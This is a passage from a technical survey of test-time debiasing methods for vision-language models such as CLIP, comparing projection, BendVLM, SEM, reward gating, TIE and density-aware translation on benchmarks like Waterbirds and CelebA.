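The choice of language model again makes a large difference. Molahasani and colleagues compared five models on CelebA with ViT-L/14, where the untreated classifier's worst-group accuracy is 72.8%:

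| Language model | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 86.9 |

Two of the five models lowered worst-group accuracy while raising average accuracy above the untreated 87.6%. A user who looked only at the average would choose Llama 3.2, which lowered worst-group accuracy the most. o1 did worse than GPT-4o mini, although Molahasani and colleagues conclude that more capable models work better. All of these models are now old, and their ranking gives little reason to think general capability alone ensures a good list.

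In their October 2026 tests, Mertia and colleagues found a smaller gain on Waterbirds, from 39.6% to 67.9% for PRISM and to 53.4% for PRISM-mini, but they used a higher-resolution version of the encoder, so the results are not directly comparable with the original ones. On BFFHQ, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 87.6% and PRISM-mini raised it only to 39.2%, which suggests that learning from full scene descriptions can help far more than projection.

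The benefit depends on how the user classifies the images afterwards. Mertia and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on labelled Waterbirds embeddings, and there PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%. PRISM also scored below the untreated embeddings on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts.

### A corpus for a bias that the user names

In *Target Bias Is All You Need*, the user names the kind of bias, such as gender or background, and a language model supplies the vocabulary. Jang and colleagues then train on this vocabulary and ordinary unlabelled images. Like PRISM, the method uses no labelled examples from the target task. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to avoid the difficulty of collecting enough images of minority groups.

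GPT-3.5 wrote the lists, which appear in the paper's supplementary material. The gender list contains 72 words, including "uncle", "aunt", "emperor" and "empress", and the background list contains 94 scenes. Jang and colleagues combine the entries with 20 opening phrases such as "portrait of". The background images are about 23,500 animal photographs from MS-COCO and 126,700 photographs from ImageNet. The gender images are about 26,000 pictures of people from three collections.

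Small networks learn to split each image embedding into a bias component and a neutral component. Jang and colleagues guide the split with centred kernel alignment, which compares two sets of embeddings through their patterns of similarity. For n images, each matched with a phrase from the list, one n × n table holds the similarities among the images and another holds those among their phrases. The alignment is the cosine between the two tables after centring, so it is high if images resemble each other when their phrases do. The images and phrases don't have to lie in the same region of the joint space, which makes the measure less sensitive to the modality gap than a direct comparison of image and phrase embeddings.

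The Waterbirds results are uneven. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.5% to 66.6%, slightly above the 64.2% that Jang and colleagues measured for calibrated projection. With ResNet-50 it rose from 32.1% to 50.0%, far below calibrated projection's 69.8%, and average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 72.5%. They evaluated 1,199 images, so these figures are less precise than results on the full test set.

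Worst-group accuracy also depends on how many phrases each image is matched with. In one ablation, it was 82.0% when each image was matched with only its closest phrase and 75.2% when matched with its ten closest.

The lists contain errors that a person could easily correct. The age list includes "cradle" and "ancestor", and repeats several words. The background list includes "A serene pond with ducks" and "A meadow with birds". These errors are more serious because, on Waterbirds, a description of a pond with ducks partly describes the class that the neutral component should preserve.

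### Whether text reveals what a vision model learned

RoboShot and PRISM assume that features which often occur together in text also occur together in the images that trained the vision model. Molahasani and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to how language models learn. A model that predicts the next word gives "desert" a high probability after "camel" if the two words often occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A language model asked about camels should therefore mention deserts, which probably also appear in many photographs of camels.

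To test the premise, they had various bird scenes described in text and classified the descriptions with CLIP as if they were images. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for the descriptions and 38.3% for real images, which they take as evidence of a similar bias. The individual groups agree much less well:

| Group in the paper's notation | Images (%) | Descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), usual background | 99.0 | 100 |
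| (0,1), unusual background | 87.6 | 33.1 |
| (1,0), unusual background | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| (1,1), usual background | 59.8 | 96.8 |

The classifier's accuracy on descriptions is high for usual backgrounds and low for unusual ones. On images, it is more accurate for one group with an unusual background than for one with a usual background, so the background cannot explain the whole pattern. It also gets most images right in the group where it does worst on descriptions. The test uses only CLIP's own encoders, so it shows that CLIP's text embeddings contain a background bias but does not compare the language model's associations with those in CLIP's training images.

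The premise is most plausible for regularities in the world, such as ducks appearing on water. It gives no reason to expect a language model to guess features that someone introduced while assembling a dataset. Mertia and colleagues make this point about UrbanCars, where the dataset's makers pasted an object into the pictures as one of the shortcuts. A hospital's mark on an X-ray is similar, because the mark can't be guessed from the name of the disease.

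Well-known benchmarks make it harder to judge whether a language model can identify spurious features without having seen them described. Waterbirds dates from 2019, and many papers have since described its spurious feature as the background. ChatGPT's training data very likely included some of these papers, and RoboShot's prompt contains the benchmark's class names and the word "spurious". Neither Adila and colleagues nor Molahasani and colleagues tested whether the language models' answers came from memorized text.

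GPT-2 happens to serve as a control, because OpenAI released it in February 2019, before Waterbirds was published. Its list still raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 39.9%, so a language model can produce some improvement without training on text about the benchmark. This is unsurprising, since the word "waterbird" already suggests water. In CelebA, the link between hair colour and gender is less obvious from the class names, and GPT-2's list gained only 1.4 points, compared with 7.8 for ChatGPT's. That difference could arise because ChatGPT's training data included text about the benchmark, but ChatGPT is also much more capable and was given a better prompt. A fairer test would use a new dataset whose shortcut no one has described in print, and would check the language model's list against that shortcut before removing anything.

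## Removal that adapts to each query

Projection, calibration and PRISM each apply one matrix to every embedding, which assumes that a feature has the same direction wherever it occurs. For gender, the difference between the embeddings of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" would have to equal the difference between those of "a male dancer" and "a female dancer". But the text encoder may represent gender differently for the two jobs, because male and female dancers often wear different costumes, while doctors of either gender tend to wear the same white coat. Such variation seems to be common, since much of the difference between the male and female versions of Chuang and colleagues' job prompts was specific to the job.

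For example, let g be the general direction for gender and c a perpendicular direction for costume, both of length 1. Suppose male and female dancers differ along d = 0.8g + 0.6c, and the prompt "a dancer" leans toward women by half of d, or 0.4g + 0.3c. Removing g leaves 0.3c. This reduces the bias, measured by the dot product with d, from 0.5 to 0.18, so 36% of it remains. Removing d instead would eliminate the bias.

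### BendVLM: directions for one query, then reference images

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes new directions for every query. For "a picture of a nurse", a language model generates "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse". The method subtracts the query's embedding from each of their embeddings and also includes embeddings of general prompts, such as "a picture of a man", to reduce noise. It then uses orthogonal projection to remove the span of all these vectors from the query's embedding.

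The result can still be more similar to photographs of women than of men, because the directions come only from text. BendVLM therefore adds a step that uses reference images with gender labels. It selects the 100 images of men and the 100 images of women that are most similar to the partly cleaned query z′. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two sets, the aim is to find the vector of length 1 closest to z′ that has the same dot product with both. Collecting the terms in Gerych and colleagues' solution gives

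$$z^{*} \propto z' - \frac{\delta\cdot z'}{\|\delta\|^2}\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$$

So this step is also an orthogonal projection, but its direction comes from images. In the paper's illustration, the difference between the average similarity of "doctor" to images of men and to images of women falls from 0.10 to 0.05 after the text step and to zero after the image step. For attributes with more than two groups, Gerych and colleagues use a numerical solver, although projecting out the span of the differences between the group averages would satisfy the same conditions.

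The reference images need labels for the attribute but not for the class, so a query can name a job that nobody anticipated. Gerych and colleagues suggest that CLIP itself could supply noisy gender labels. In most of their tests, the reference images came from the same dataset as the images being searched.

BendVLM reduced bias in searches for stereotype words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". Here MaxSkew compares the makeup of the top 500 results with that of the dataset instead of an even split. On FairFace with ViT-B/16, BendVLM lowered MaxSkew for gender from 0.338 to 0.080, whereas fixed projection raised it to 0.520. BendVLM lowered MaxSkew for race from 0.808 to 0.553, while fixed projection left it unchanged.

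An ablation on CelebA separates the effects of the two steps, using queries that name hair colours. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random image with the hair colour named in the query scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC reported here is for the gender with the lower value.

| Treatment | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew, ViT-L/14 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | AUC, ViT-L/14 |
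|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.307 | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| Fixed projection | 0.252 | 0.295 | 0.775 | 0.807 |
| Text step only | 0.299 | 0.308 | 0.772 | 0.796 |
| Image step only | 0.256 | 0.204 | 0.700 | 0.754 |
| Both steps | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.772 | 0.802 |

The text step alone did no better than fixed projection on either measure, so tailoring the text directions to the query brought no clear benefit here. Adding labelled images did help, but Gerych and colleagues did not test a fixed direction computed from the same images, so it is unclear whether the images also have to be tailored to the query.

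The reference images need not match the search collection closely. With FairFace as the reference for CelebA, MaxSkew was 0.220 for ViT-B/16 and 0.116 for ViT-L/14, both still better than fixed projection. The effect on image captions was less clear. Gerych and colleagues picked 20 photographs with harmful captions and judged that BendVLM made 6 captions less harmful and 3 more harmful, with no change in the other 11.

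### The closed-form method: keeping part of the attribute

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, also compute directions for each query, but they use no images to find them and deliberately leave some of the attribute in place.

For the query "a photo of a doctor", GPT-5 writes an anchor prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor", and variants such as "a photo of a man doctor". The method averages the embeddings of each anchor and its variants, which reduces the influence of any one word's connotations, and rescales the result to length 1. The differences between these group averages define the attribute directions, so the shared word "doctor" largely cancels out.

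The method then splits the original embedding into an attribute part of length a, which lies along these directions, and a neutral part of length n at right angles to them. Full projection deletes the attribute part. Lian and colleagues instead shorten it to a length α and lengthen the neutral part until the whole vector has length 1 again. A larger α leaves more of the attribute but keeps the new embedding u closer to the original e. To balance the two costs, they divide each by its largest possible value and choose the α that makes them equal:

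$$\frac{\alpha}{a} = \frac{1-\cos(u,e)}{1-n}$$

This equation has an exact solution, so the method needs no training. If a = 0.6 and n = 0.8, α is about 0.24. The new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original, compared with 0.80 after full projection.

The share of the attribute part that remains varies little between queries. It is 40% in this example, about 38% when the attribute part is very small, and never more than 50%. The method therefore adapts the direction of removal to the query much more than the amount removed. Lian and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other vector has both less of the attribute and a higher similarity to the original. Full projection and leaving the embedding unchanged also meet this condition.

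The utility guarantee limits how far an embedding can move, and so how much the similarity between an image and a text can change, but the limit is loose. If the attribute part has length 0.3 in both embeddings, their cosine could still change by up to 0.38, enough to reverse many classifications. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings and does not ensure performance on measures such as F1 or recall. The fairness condition also compares the embedding only with group prompts, not with images of the groups.

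Their tests nevertheless show little loss of performance. The table gives results for ViT-L/14. F1 measures accuracy, penalising both false positives and missed examples. The group gap is the difference between groups in the share of examples classified correctly, for the class where that difference is largest. The groups are defined by gender and age combined on CelebA, and by gender alone on FACET, where the classes are occupations.

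| Treatment | CelebA F1 (%) | CelebA group gap | FACET F1 (%) | FACET group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 49.8 |
| Fixed projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 50.2 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 |
| Closed-form method | 56.5 | 40.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 |

RoboShot narrows the group gaps as much as the closed-form method does, but both leave most of the gap. RoboShot lowers F1, while the closed-form method raises F1 on CelebA and barely changes it on FACET.

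The retrieval results are stronger. On Flickr30K, gender MaxSkew@1000 fell from 0.203 to 0.118, while recall, the share of captions with the right photograph in the top five, fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%. Fixed projection reduced the skew to 0.141 but lowered recall to 84.4%. On COCO, MaxSkew for combinations of gender and skin tone fell from 0.134 to 0.101, and recall fell from 83.8% to 81.1%. The COCO test is less informative because the top 1,000 results include almost three-quarters of the 1,368 candidates, which limits MaxSkew to 0.31.

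Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek v3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed the fairness scores. RoboShot depends much more on the language model, probably because it uses the model to guess what could mislead a classifier, whereas this method uses it only to reword a prompt. Editing both the images and the text gave less skew on Flickr30K than editing either alone, which gave about 0.13. But the ablations do not compare the method with full removal of the same directions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from keeping part of the attribute.

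### Sparse Embedding Modulation

In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) look for individual features within the text embedding instead of directions to project out. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the embedding from that list. Each number measures how active one feature is. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as "woman" or "hospital". Their autoencoders have 16,384 features, and training one on 8.5 million captions took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

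Sparse Embedding Modulation (SEM) gives every feature a relevance score, which is the share of 328 varied neutral prompts in which the feature is less active than in the query. If the user names a bias, each feature also gets a bias score. This is high if the feature is more active in prompts about one group, such as women, than in both the neutral prompts and the prompts about other groups. The two scores determine a multiplier:

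$$M = (1 + \text{relevance} - \text{bias})^2$$

The feature's new activity is M times its activity in the query plus (1 − M) times its median activity in the neutral prompts. A feature with a relevance of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9 has M = 0.09, so it moves almost all the way to the neutral value. If the relevance is 0.9 and the bias score is 0.1, M is 3.24 and the feature becomes more active. The autoencoder then turns the edited list back into an embedding.

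This rule preserves features that the query activates strongly, even when the activation comes from a stereotype. If "a photo of a nurse" activates the feature for women more strongly than 95% of the neutral prompts do, the relevance is 0.95. Even with a bias score of 1, M is 0.90, so the feature stays almost unchanged.

SEM has three versions. The bias-agnostic version uses paraphrases of the query and no list of biases, and sets M to the square of the relevance score. Another version uses prompts for the named bias, and the full version uses both paraphrases and bias prompts. The table compares the three versions with other methods on a higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14. The MaxSkew values are for stereotype queries on FairFace.

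| Treatment | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | Gender MaxSkew@500 | Race MaxSkew@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 78.0 | 0.326 | 0.798 |
| Fixed projection | 47.7 | 78.5 | 0.164 | 0.783 |
| Calibrated projection | 48.2 | 81.4 | 0.206 | 0.657 |
| PRISM | 65.7 | 83.5 | 0.230 | 0.614 |
| SEM, paraphrases | 52.3 | 74.4 | 0.328 | 0.624 |
| SEM, bias prompts | 63.1 | 82.4 | 0.298 | 0.706 |
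| SEM, both | 68.4 | 82.0 | 0.299 | 0.624 |
| BendVLM | 42.1 | 76.2 | 0.080 | 0.577 |
| SEM (both), then BendVLM | 74.1 | 82.7 | 0.087 | 0.436 |

SEM improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 29 points but barely reduces gender skew in search, where its protection of strongly active features may be a disadvantage. BendVLM nearly eliminates gender skew but helps little on Waterbirds, possibly because it selects reference images by similarity, without class labels. Most images on land show landbirds, so some of the land images it selects for "waterbird" may show the wrong class. The difference between the averages would then include part of the class direction. Using both methods gives the best result on Waterbirds, although average accuracy falls from 86.2% to 80.8%.

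SEM's gains do not come only from its sparse features. With ViT-B/16, the paraphrase version raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.0% to about 50%, but taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary embeddings raised it to 56.3%. With the larger encoder, the median reached only 40.0%. SEM also depends on strengthening relevant features. When Guimard and colleagues left the relevance score out of the version with bias prompts, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 43.3% to 8.1% with ViT-B/16.

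The features also separate concepts only partially. Guimard and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify professions from text embeddings, then tried to predict gender from the probe's outputs alone. They succeeded 92.3% of the time with ordinary ViT-B/16 embeddings and 80.0% with sparse features, compared with 50% for guessing. For race, the figures were 95.7% and 75.5%, compared with about 14% for guessing.

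### Reward gating: when to leave a query alone

Removing gender from a search for toasters can only do harm. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a test, or gate, to decide whether each query needs debiasing. Let S be the cosine similarity, q the query, y* the best match for it, and A a set of prompts such as "a photo of a female person". The method applies debiasing if

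$$S(q, y^{*}) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} S(a, y^{*}) < 0.02$$

For instance, if the best match for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.26 with the query and an average similarity of 0.25 with the attribute prompts, the difference is 0.01 and the method applies debiasing. If the best match for "a toaster" has similarities of 0.30 and 0.18, the difference is 0.12 and the method does not apply it.

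The method debiases by temporarily retraining the encoder that processes the query, rather than by deleting a direction. It trains with a reward, as in reinforcement learning, and restores the original weights before the next query. The reward always favours candidates that a separate CLIP model scores as good matches. When the gate is on, the reward also penalises candidates from groups that are overrepresented among the top 1,024. The method estimates each candidate's group from average embeddings of a dataset with attribute labels.

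In a test of age bias on UTKFace with ViT-B/16, debiasing every query reduced MaxSkew to 0.149 but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. With the gate, MaxSkew was almost the same at 0.151, and ImageNet accuracy was 70.4%.

The gate turned debiasing on for 99.9% of UTKFace queries, 99.8% of FACET queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries. These datasets are easy to tell apart because UTKFace and FACET consist of pictures of people and ImageNet mostly shows objects, so a simple person detector might do as well. The gate made mistakes on pictures of objects that also contained people, or human figurines on a cake, and on pictures of people in which objects or scenery dominated. The threshold also needs adjusting for each model. With BLIP, another image-text model, the same threshold turned debiasing on for only 86.2% of UTKFace queries and for 8.1% of ImageNet queries.

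The gate also turns on for queries that ask for a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor", so only the reward for good matches helps preserve the requested gender in the results. On FACET, the share of the top ten results with the requested gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2% with the reward, and to 53.2% when Han and colleagues removed it.

They compared reward gating with three other methods for race on FairFace. CLIP-clip deletes the embedding coordinates that carry the most information about the attribute labels, and Joint V-L trains a correction for images and text together. The third method, from Chuang and colleagues, is described as using projection, but it is unclear from the description whether it includes calibration.

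| Treatment | MaxSkew@1000, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew@1000, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet (%), ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%), ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.568 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.544 | 0.713 | 68.0 | 62.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | 0.518 | 0.595 | 67.0 | 61.8 |
| Joint V-L | 0.353 | 0.503 | 68.1 | 63.1 |
| Reward gating | 0.372 | 0.389 | 70.3 | 69.7 |

The prompt-based projection barely reduced the skew with ViT-B/16 and slightly increased it with ViT-B/32. Reward gating did much better with both encoders, though Joint V-L had the lowest skew with ViT-B/16. The comparison did not include BendVLM, which also uses labelled images.

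Most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from the larger, separate CLIP model (ViT-L/14). In a test of gender bias on UTKFace, a reward model of the same size as the encoder reduced skew about as much as the larger one, but ImageNet accuracy rose only to 68.7% with ViT-B/16 and 64.2% with ViT-B/32. The method also reduced a bias that isn't social. With the background as the attribute, MaxSkew for neutral bird searches on Waterbirds fell from 0.239 to 0.186.

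### What each method needs

| Method | Text | Images and labels | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BendVLM | A version of the query for each group | Reference images with attribute labels | A language-model request, a search of the reference images and two projections |
| Closed-form method | Several versions of the query for each group | None | Language-model requests and a short calculation |
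| SEM | Neutral prompts, plus bias prompts, paraphrases or both | None | One pass through a trained autoencoder, plus a language-model request if it uses paraphrases |
| Reward gating | Attribute prompts | Images with attribute labels, and a separate CLIP model | 3 training steps with the gate off, 10 with it on |

Reward gating is the only one of the four methods that requires access to the model's weights. The others can work with embeddings from a provider. Reward gating is also slow, taking 111 milliseconds per query with the gate off and 467 with it on, compared with 4.5 for untreated CLIP. For BendVLM, Gerych and colleagues suggest that simple text processing could insert words like "male" and "female" into the query if a language model is too expensive.

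This overhead matters most in a search engine, where every new query needs its own edit. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can edit its prompts once and reuse them. A fixed list doesn't reduce the overhead of reward gating, which in classification treats each image as a new query and retrains the image encoder every time.

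## Shifting and rescoring image embeddings at test time

Most of the methods so far delete or shrink a direction. TIE instead adds a vector to each image embedding, while density-aware translation leaves the embeddings unchanged and corrects their similarity scores.

### Translation and projection

A translation adds the same vector to every embedding in a set, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A projection instead flattens the set along the removed direction.

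For example, let the first coordinate represent the background (positive for water) and the second the bird (positive for waterbirds). The average embedding is (1, 0.5) for waterbirds on water and (1, −0.5) for landbirds on water. The classifier's score is 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, and it predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. The phrase for water gives the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), which also points partly toward waterbirds.

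| Treatment | Waterbirds on water | Score | Landbirds on water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | (1, −0.5) | 0.20 |
| Projection | (0.12, −0.16) | −0.06 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 |
| Translation by −0.8v | (0.36, 0.02) | 0.23 | (0.36, −0.98) | −0.57 |

The classifier labels both groups as waterbirds before projection and as landbirds after it. Projection subtracts 1.1v from the waterbirds and only 0.5v from the landbirds, which shrinks the difference between their scores from 0.80 to 0.22. Translation subtracts the average amount, 0.8v, from both, so the difference stays at 0.80 and the classifier labels both groups correctly.

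Translation has two drawbacks. If a photograph has more water than average, the excess remains after the shift, whereas an accurate projection would remove it. The shift must also differ between water and land photographs, because adding the same vector to every image only moves the threshold between the classes. Translation therefore requires knowing or guessing each image's background.

### TIE: a shift for each background

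Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, introduce text prompt based image embedding translation (TIE). They model an embedding as one coordinate for the spurious feature, one for the class, and noise in the rest. The first two coordinates have averages of 1 or −1, depending on the background a and the class y. For a fixed classifier with weights w, they look for the vector that maximises the sum of the groups' accuracies when added to the embeddings of all images with background a.

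On one background, the scores of the two classes form two bell curves of equal width, so the best threshold lies midway between their averages. If μ is a group's average embedding, the shift must satisfy

$$w\cdot v_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(\mu_{1,a}+\mu_{-1,a})$$

Lu and colleagues choose the vector −½(μ₁,ₐ + μ₋₁,ₐ), which they call the optimal translation in their theorem. It equals (−a, 0, …, 0), the spurious feature with its sign reversed. For any one classifier, many other vectors do equally well, because the condition fixes only the dot product of the shift with w. Their vector differs from these others because it satisfies the condition for every w.

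With two classes, TIE is therefore equivalent to using a separate threshold for each background. Chuang and colleagues report that the cosine similarity to the water prompt is 0.04 higher for "waterbird" than for "landbird", while the similarity to the land prompt is 0.10 lower. Subtracting 0.25 times the matching background prompt's embedding from each image embedding would lower the waterbird score relative to the landbird score by 0.01 for photographs with water backgrounds, and raise it by 0.025 for those with land backgrounds.

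Lu and colleagues also use the model to compare TIE with RoboShot's projection, and conclude that projection is better only when the phrase describes the spurious feature almost perfectly. Their formula for projection contains an error, since it makes accuracy after a perfect removal depend on the size of the class weight, but the conclusion still holds when the error is corrected. With unit variances and equal weights on background and class, worst-group accuracy is 84% for projection and 76% for translation if the phrase matches the background direction exactly. If the phrase has a cosine of 0.89 with the background direction and otherwise points toward the class, accuracy is 67% for projection and 71% for translation.

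In practice, TIE embeds a prompt such as "a photo with a water background", scales it to length 1 and calls the result vₐ. It then replaces each image embedding h that has background a:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathrm{mean}(h\cdot v_a)$$

The mean is over images with that background. In theory, it should weight both classes equally, which would require class labels. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the classes' average dot products on Waterbirds (p = 0.78 and 0.40 for two encoders), so they use the plain mean. This does not prove that the averages are equal, but the plain mean gave close to the best worst-group accuracy when they tried other values of λ.

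TIE uses the true spurious label of every test image. The variant TIE\* infers the label from the background prompt most similar to the image. A wrong label shifts the image embedding in the wrong direction. In the example above, if TIE\* labeled a landbird on water as having a land background and added 0.8v, the image's waterbird score would rise from 0.20 to 0.97.

### Results for TIE

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Lu and colleagues used three other datasets. ISIC has photographs of skin lesions, some with a coloured patch that appears only beside benign lesions. The COVID-19 dataset has chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of site, grouped by world region. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%).

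| Dataset | Encoder | Untreated | TIE | TIE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 78.8 | 61.6 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 47.5 | 56.1 | 52.5 |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
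| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 52.2 | 50.2 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Using guessed spurious labels instead of true ones lowers performance only slightly on CelebA, probably because CLIP recognises gender easily, but by up to 19 points on Waterbirds. With ViT-B/32, guesses from a small network that Lu and colleagues trained on 1,000 labelled backgrounds worked nearly as well as the true labels.

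The wording of the background prompts also affects the results. With ViT-L/14, TIE\* reached 54.0% with "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% with "water" and "land", and 65.3% with averages of specific terms such as "lake" and "farmland". Results with ResNet-50 remain weak even with true labels, since calibrated projection reached 64.8% in the same comparison. Lu and colleagues suspect that, in that model, the text direction for the background does not match the image direction.

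Part of TIE\*'s gain may come from moving the overall threshold. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested mean-centring, which subtracts the average image embedding from all images and the average text embedding from all prompts. Apart from rescaling, this can only move the threshold, yet it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 53.7%. The gain was smaller with ViT-B/32 (41.4% to 47.2%), where TIE\* has a clearer advantage.

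The ISIC result may have a similar explanation. The two spurious prompts for ISIC are "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch". If the word "no" has little effect on BiomedCLIP's text embeddings, as tends to be the case with CLIP, both groups receive nearly the same shift.

Ye and colleagues had less success when they ran TIE\* as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over five models, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 36.7% to 38.4%, and lowered it on CelebA from 75.3% to 69.8%. On CelebA, AltCLIP fell from 80.2% to 48.6%, while the average for the other four models rose by about one point. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, they measured 39.1% for TIE\*, far below the 61.6% originally reported.

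### Density-aware translation

Density-aware translation (DAT), from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, lowers an image's similarity to a group prompt if the image is atypical of that group. It needs a set of reference images for each group, with 56 images per group for Waterbirds and 40 to 128 for the other datasets. DAT builds each set by repeatedly adding the image that keeps the set's average closest to the average of all available images in the group.

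For a new image with embedding z, DAT finds its k nearest neighbours in each reference set, with k = 10 in most tests. Let r(z) be the distance from z to the k-th neighbour, and r(o) the corresponding distance for a neighbour o. The measure of untypicality, called the simplified local outlier factor, is

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{neighbours}}\frac{r(z)}{r(o)}$$

D is about 1 if the image's neighbours are as close to it as their own neighbours are to them, and larger if the image is more isolated. DAT then divides the image's similarity to the group prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", by D raised to the power λ. For each class, it also averages the corrected group scores with the image's similarity to the plain class prompt. DAT chooses the class with the highest of all these scores.

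Suppose an image of a landbird on water has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for waterbirds in water and 0.25 to the correct prompt, and D is 1.05 for the wrong group and 1 for the correct one. With λ = 1, the wrong group's score is 0.257, still higher than the correct group's 0.25. With λ = 10, the setting for DAT on Waterbirds, the wrong group's score falls to 0.166, so the correct group has the higher score. At that setting, a 1% difference in D changes a score by about 10%, so the reference images can easily outweigh the text.

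To justify this correction, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues start from the uneven spread of CLIP's embeddings and model each group with a Kent distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere with elliptical contours. The logarithm of its density p has one term that grows with the cosine to the group's central direction and another that depends on where the image lies within the ellipse. Cosine similarity captures only the first. They assume that log D equals −α log p plus a constant and a bounded error. Dividing the score by D^λ then adds αλ log p to its logarithm, which restores the missing term.

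That assumption is questionable because D compares an image's surroundings with those of its neighbours, so it is about 1 in the middle of both a dense cluster and an evenly sparse one. The plain distance r(z) tracks density more directly, yet it gave at most 71.5% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, compared with 75.1% for D. DAT therefore seems to work more by detecting outliers than by restoring the density. It can also lower the correct group's score, because waterbirds on land tend to have a higher D for their own group than for landbirds on water.

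DAT uses true spurious labels for the reference images but not for the test images. The variant DAT\* infers those reference labels from text, as TIE\* does. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%), with the difference from TIE or TIE\* in brackets.

| Dataset | Encoder | DAT | DAT\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 75.1 (+3.7) | 64.0 (+2.8) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 83.3 (+4.5) | 79.8 (+18.2) |
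| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 75.1 (+22.1) | 63.7 (+29.6) |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.5 (−4.1) | 78.5 (−4.1) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 84.9 (+0.3) | 84.9 (+3.0) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 80.8 (+5.5) | 78.5 (+3.2) |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 65.2 (+13.1) | 72.4 (+22.2) |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 27.8 (+7.6) | 18.6 (−1.2) |

The largest gains on Waterbirds are with ResNet-50, where TIE's text direction works poorly. The COVID-19 percentages are consistent with groups of at most a few dozen X-rays, so those gains may amount to only a few images. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, both versions score slightly below the untreated classifier's 78.9%. Assigning 15% of the reference images to the wrong group hardly changed DAT's results on Waterbirds.

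Hasanebrahimi and colleagues misprint some of the baseline results they copied from the TIE paper. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they list 60.8% instead of 64.8% for calibrated projection, and 69.6% instead of 26.6% for RoboShot. With the correct figures, DAT still has the highest worst-group accuracy in this setting.

### What counts as zero-shot

TIE and DAT are both described as zero-shot, but they use different information about the target dataset. The table includes DIAL, from *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026), and SAGE, Ye and colleagues' method for choosing prompts.

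| Method | Named spurious feature | Images from the target dataset | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIE | Yes | To set λ | Spurious feature, including for test images |
| TIE\* | Yes | To set λ | None |
| DAT | Yes | Reference sets | Class and spurious feature, for reference images |
| DAT\* | Yes | Reference sets | Class, for reference images |
| DIAL | Yes (no for its variant DIAL+) | The collection to be classified | None |
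| SAGE | No | Only the image to be classified | None |

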